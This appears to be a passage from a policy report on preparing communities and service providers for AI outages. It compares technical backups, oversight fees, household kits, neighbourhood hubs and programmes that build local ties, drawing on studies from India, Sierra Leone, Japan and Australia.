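Rules can also exempt most uses of AI. Firms in the British survey rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly important. A bank could have strict backups for those and none for the program that summarises meetings. This would still cost money, since the 7% may do much more than 7% of the work, but it should ease the fear that backups will slow every use of AI.

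Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper published on 3 December, that the United States should act now, while changes to the use of AI in critical infrastructure are still affordable. They want federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations to apply to AI the established practices that have made earlier technologies resilient. As a warning, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course.

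The care company shows why it is easier to start drills early. When its agent arrives, five of its staff can plan a round, and paying two of them to practise once a month is cheap. Ten years later all five have left, and the company has to find someone to teach planning before it can run a drill.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. Energy, water and communications companies increasingly use AI, and AI needs electricity, water and communications. If a grid operator needed an AI service to restart the grid, and the service's data centre needed power from that grid, neither could start. So an operator's fallback has to work without outside power as well as without AI.

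### Who pays and who is left out

European regulators charge critical suppliers to the financial sector for the cost of overseeing them. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their own oversight costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). They have asked suppliers for data on their income from such services, which could become the basis for a fee. In an earlier consultation, suppliers wanted to limit the cost of complying, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information. Bank customers will presumably pay part of the fee, because suppliers will pass some of it on.

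These fees pay for supervision, and each firm still has to buy its own backups. That is harder for the care company. Its printed list and monthly practice add only about 12p to the cost of each visit, but a rival without them can offer a lower price. A council that chooses the cheapest bid would then reward the least prepared company. If the council required every bidder to have a rehearsed fallback, no company could be undercut for having one, and the public would pay the extra 12p per visit.

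Price thinks state and federal governments should maintain essential skills, since no single employer has enough reason to train people it may never need. AI companies could also contribute. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, far more than public grants so far. But a donor can choose which risks to fund, and a company that sells AI agents may be reluctant to pay people to practise working without them.

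The continuity rules are weakest where the imaginary town would need them most. DORA and the British regime cover finance. The EU's wider cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires larger organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health care to plan for keeping their services going, but it mostly leaves out organisations with fewer than 50 staff. Many home-care companies, pharmacies and doctors' surgeries are smaller than that. Volunteer groups that provide lifts and meals are smaller still, and a legal duty to hold drills might make people give up volunteering.

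ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* points out that the US government has not formally recognised the AI sector as critical infrastructure, as it has the energy and water sectors. The AI sector therefore has no comparable arrangements for sharing information with officials or agreeing standards of protection. Officials also have no map of which essential services rely on which AI company, so in an outage they would have to ask around to find out.

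## Building local ties and preparing households

Neighbours could provide backup for the small care companies and volunteer groups that continuity rules leave out. But evidence that people with friends nearby cope better doesn't show that a council can create those friendships. Two neighbours may rely on each other because they have lived next door for thirty years, which no programme can arrange.

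### Can a programme create ties?

An experiment with small loans in India suggests that regular meetings can build local ties. Feigenberg, Field and Pande (2013), in *The Economic Returns to Social Interaction*, studied 100 groups of about ten women in Kolkata who were taking out their first loans. They randomly assigned each group to repay at weekly or monthly meetings. Meetings took 18 minutes on average, and most women chatted while they waited their turn. More than a year after the ten-month loan ended, women from the weekly groups saw each other 37% more often outside meetings than women from the monthly groups. They were also about a third as likely to default on their next loan, although by then everyone had the same repayment schedule. The researchers think these women were more willing to help each other through bad weeks.

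Weekly meetings took at most 13 hours of each woman's time over the ten months, about ten hours more than monthly ones. But women attended less often when they did not repay at every meeting. Feigenberg and colleagues told a third set of groups to meet weekly and repay monthly. Only half of these groups held even the minimum number of meetings, and attendance averaged 56%, compared with 81% in the groups that repaid at every meeting.

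AI agents take over errands that can bring people together. If an app had collected the money, the women would have had little reason to sit in the same room. A council that wants residents to know each other may therefore do better to give them a shared job than to hold a social evening.

Programmes can also strengthen people's ties to officials. *Building Resilient Health Systems* (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at 254 government clinics in Sierra Leone that began before the 2014 Ebola epidemic. At a third of the clinics, residents and staff met over nine months to air complaints and promise each other improvements. Another third competed for public awards, and the rest carried on as before. When Ebola arrived, people reported 62% more cases around the clinics in the two programmes than around the rest.

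Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation that ran the trial, notes in a summary under the same title that the share of patients who tested positive was no higher there. This suggests that more people were coming forward rather than catching the disease. About one in seven Ebola patients died around those clinics, compared with one in four elsewhere, and the clinics that had held meetings accounted for most of the difference. Part of the gap may be because patients with milder illness came forward, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. The awards also made patients more satisfied before the epidemic, so trusting a clinic may have mattered more than knowing its staff. Still, this is rare evidence that a programme begun in normal times helped in a later emergency.

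The evidence is weaker for a community centre in Ofunato, a Japanese city hit by the 2011 tsunami. Older residents opened the Ibasho Café there in 2013, offering a library, homework help for children and help with home repairs. *Social capital building interventions and self-reported post-disaster recovery in Ofunato, Japan* (Lee, Aldrich and colleagues, 2022) used an autumn 2014 survey of more than 1,100 residents, 114 of whom had visited the café. Each step up a seven-point scale of visits, from never to daily, went with 18% higher odds of reporting more progress in the family's recovery and 14% higher odds of reporting more progress in the neighbourhood's.

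Visitors differed from other residents in ways that might explain this. For example, 70% belonged to a voluntary organisation, compared with 55% of non-visitors, and they trusted their neighbours more. Lee and colleagues therefore used two methods to match visitors with similar people who had never visited. The link with family recovery held under both methods, but the link with neighbourhood recovery disappeared under one.

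Matching can adjust only for differences that the survey covered. Because residents answered the survey only once, the results can't show whether the café helped families recover or whether families who had already recovered were more likely to visit. Residents also rated their own recovery, and enjoying the café might have raised their ratings without improving their circumstances. One of the researchers works for Ibasho, the organisation that promotes these centres.

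Reviews of many programmes are less encouraging. Cairns, Maguire and colleagues (2022), in *What works to improve social capital?*, found 27 studies that measured belonging, support or cohesion before and after a programme, but the programmes were too varied to show what works in general. Only two kinds, group tai chi and the National Citizen Service, had good results in more than one strong study. The National Citizen Service was an English summer scheme of outdoor trips and volunteering for teenagers, and its evaluators followed them for only three to five months.

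3ie's *Does community-driven development build social cohesion or infrastructure?* (2019) covers a much more ambitious approach, in which funders let communities choose and run their own projects. These programmes built a lot of small infrastructure but had no effect on social cohesion. Many residents had heard of the programmes, but few went to the meetings and fewer spoke. The women in Kolkata, by contrast, met the same nine or so people every week.

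### What ties might be worth

Even if a programme can create local ties, a town has to decide whether to spend its money on that or on something else. Daniel Aldrich has compared seawalls with social infrastructure, meaning places such as community centres, libraries and parks. He used data from his study with Ye on deaths among people over 65 in neighbourhoods that the 2011 tsunami reached. After adjustment for the height of the wave, distance from the sea and other factors, each extra metre of seawall was associated with a death rate 0.23 percentage points lower, and each extra centre, library or park per 1,000 residents with a rate 0.15 points lower.

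Aldrich assumes that adding a metre to a 420-metre wall costs about $5 million and a community centre about $1 million. He calculates that spending $5 million on five more centres would lower the death rate by 0.80 points, but this figure includes the benefit of the two centres he assumes the neighbourhood already has. The five new centres alone would lower it by 0.57 points, which is still about two and a half times the benefit of the wall.

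The benefits probably wouldn't add up this way. A neighbourhood of 1,500 people would struggle to fill seven community centres, so the last would surely do less good than the first. Aldrich also matched neighbourhoods that had more social infrastructure than average with similar ones that had less. The death rate was 1.1 points lower in the neighbourhoods with more, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no difference. If 400 of the 1,500 residents were over 65, a 0.57-point fall in their death rate would save about two lives in a very rare kind of tsunami. But people can use a community centre every week, and unlike a seawall, it may help in a heatwave.

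In *The hidden power of community*, Ulubasoglu, Pullabhotla and colleagues tried to estimate the monetary value of local ties. The Australian Red Cross commissioned the study from Deakin University in 2024. The researchers combined a long-running national survey with records of bushfires and storms between 2001 and 2019. They sorted local areas into thirds by how often residents said neighbours helped each other and how much residents trusted their neighbours.

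On average, the disasters had no detectable effect on people's life satisfaction, mental health or income, so for most people there was no harm for local ties to reduce. Bushfires did harm some groups, including older, unemployed and divorced people and those in remote places, mainly where ties were weakest. In remote areas with little trust, life satisfaction fell by about 0.26 points on a ten-point scale for each percentage point of the area that burned. The researchers found no clear fall where trust was stronger.

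They then estimated the windfall, such as a lottery win or an inheritance, that would raise life satisfaction by as much as stronger ties protected it. Moving from the third of areas with the weakest ties to the middle third was worth A$3,808 a year to each person in remote Australia and A$396 a year to each person over 66. For an average remote community of 6,770 people, that is more than A$25 million a year.

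These figures estimate what local ties might be worth, but Ulubasoglu and colleagues didn't test or cost any way of moving a community from the weakest third to the middle. At most, the figures set a ceiling on what such a programme should cost if it worked, and that ceiling depends heavily on the method. The benefit to mental health in remote areas was worth A$5,940 a year by the windfall method but A$962 by a method based on what people would pay for better health. The researchers looked at many groups, so some of the effects probably arose by chance. They call their estimates a starting point for further investigation.

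### Kits, brochures and hubs

Governments can also help households manage by themselves for a while, which doesn't depend on local ties. In March 2025 the European Commission announced plans for guidelines to help people cope alone for at least 72 hours. The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025) reports that the idea came partly from Germany and the Nordic countries, which had already given residents pamphlets and apps. According to Euronews (2025), several member states had similar advice covering different lengths of time. Sweden sent the brochure *If Crisis or War Comes* to every household in 2018 and a new edition in late 2024, and advises people to prepare for a week.

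Three days of supplies would have been plenty in Spain's blackout, but not for the last Berlin households to get their power back. It is also uncertain how many people act on such advice. *Resilience-Rhetoric to Reality*, a 2014 review of programmes that followed disasters, found mixed results from giving people information and more promising results from helping them meet or build their community's abilities. Researchers could survey people to find out whether a brochure changed what they store at home, but would need an emergency to learn whether the change helped.

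These plans cover some digital failures. Reuters lists cyberattacks among the risks behind the European strategy, alongside natural disasters and armed aggression. Sweden's 2018 brochure asked readers to imagine that payment cards, mobile networks and the internet had stopped working. But the brochure came out before people had AI agents, and it is unclear whether any government now tells households what to do if only those agents fail.

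Most of an emergency kit would be useless in an AI outage that left the taps and lights working. In the imaginary town, where the pharmacy's agent arranges deliveries, people would need a few days' spare medicine, important phone numbers on paper and a note of what their own agent had booked. These preparations would cost almost nothing, but they would not help the old man who needs someone to give him his tablets, and doctors may be unwilling to prescribe extra supplies of some medicines.

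Neighbourhood hubs are meant for people who can't manage alone. In the Wellington region of New Zealand, emergency planners have chosen schools, halls and similar buildings where residents can gather after a large earthquake. Residents open and run these hubs themselves, using a written guide, and can contact the authorities by radio. The hubs are meant to match people who need something with people who have it, so they don't hold stocks of food or water for the neighbourhood. Large earthquakes are rare, so most of what planners know about the hubs comes from exercises.

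A hub might work even better in an AI outage than after an earthquake, since people could still phone it or drive there, and they would know from its opening that something was wrong. Carers and relatives could report missed visits, and volunteers could compile a list, as residents of Mocoa did after the flood. But somebody would have to decide when to open the hub, and a guide written for earthquakes may not cover that.

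### Who the programmes reach

Suppose the council in the imaginary town offered grants for hubs and asked streets to apply. A street with a retired teacher who is happy to fill in the forms would probably get one. A street where neighbours don't know each other would not apply, even though its residents would be the most likely to go three days without their medication and have nobody notice.

Some evidence supports this worry. In a Mexican trial, residents planned their own campaigns against the mosquitoes that spread dengue. The campaigns worked, but *Social capital is associated with lower mosquito vector indices* reports that they didn't convincingly raise social capital. Households in the campaign areas that already had high social capital were the least likely to have young mosquitoes. Women were half as likely as men to know about the programmes that 3ie reviewed. Even in Kolkata,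 nearly two-thirds of the women in each group already knew one another, so the meetings mostly brought acquaintances closer.

If the Australian estimates are right, the places with the weakest ties have the greatest need. They are also the hardest to help, as Concern Worldwide found with savings groups. A council could avoid favouring organised streets by choosing the areas itself and paying someone to knock on doors there, but results would be slower and the cost per person higher.

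Helping one group can also unsettle another. Officials in Iwanuma rehoused tsunami survivors together, and *Evaluation of Trust Within a Community After Survivor Relocation* found that the survivors' arrival was associated with lower trust among existing residents nearby, both in outsiders and in each other.

Strong ties may lead people to neglect other protection. Ulubasoglu and colleagues cite a study of about 900 villagers in Bangladesh, in which households that shared resources with their networks tended not to buy disaster insurance. Other protection can also weaken ties. In Nepal, researchers saw neighbours gradually stop helping each other once outside relief arrived. Likewise, a care company whose patients all had kind neighbours might decide it didn't need a printed list, and a town with excellent technical backups might stop bothering with hubs.

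### Cost and speed compared with technical backups

The imaginary care company could ask each of its 200 patients to name someone nearby who would check on them if a carer didn't come. At an hour per patient, this would take one person five weeks and cost about £5,000. If a quarter of the names changed each year, updating the list would cost £1,250 a year. Some patients would have nobody to name. For 40 of them, the company or the council could run a weekly lunch club, which would need an organiser one day a week.

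The costs in the table are rough and use the same £200 a day as before.

| Measure | Cost | Time before it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed list of patients | £1,300 a year | Days | Staff can still visit only a few patients |
| Named contact for each patient | £5,000, then £1,250 a year | About five weeks | Some patients have nobody to name |
| Weekly lunch club for 40 people | £10,000 a year, plus food and rent | Perhaps a year | Housebound patients can't come |

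The one-year figure for the lunch club is a guess based on Kolkata, where women met for ten months, and Sierra Leone, where the meetings took nine. The printed list and a second supplier are therefore better starting points for anyone worried about an outage next month, and the second supplier can take over within minutes. The lunch club would be poor value as protection against AI outages alone, but unlike a second supplier, it could also help in a heatwave and give lonely people weekly company.

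Named contacts come closer to competing with technical backups. They don't depend on the agent's data centre, and they can help even when a failure sets off no alarm. If a carer due at nine hasn't arrived, a neighbour who knows the schedule can ring the company at ten, so it would learn that morning that a patient had been missed. The company would have to tell contacts when to expect visits and give them a number that a person answers.

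By asking for names, the company would also learn which patients have nobody. The coordinator could mark them on the printed list, and in an outage she could assign some of her 34 daily visits to those who would otherwise see no one.
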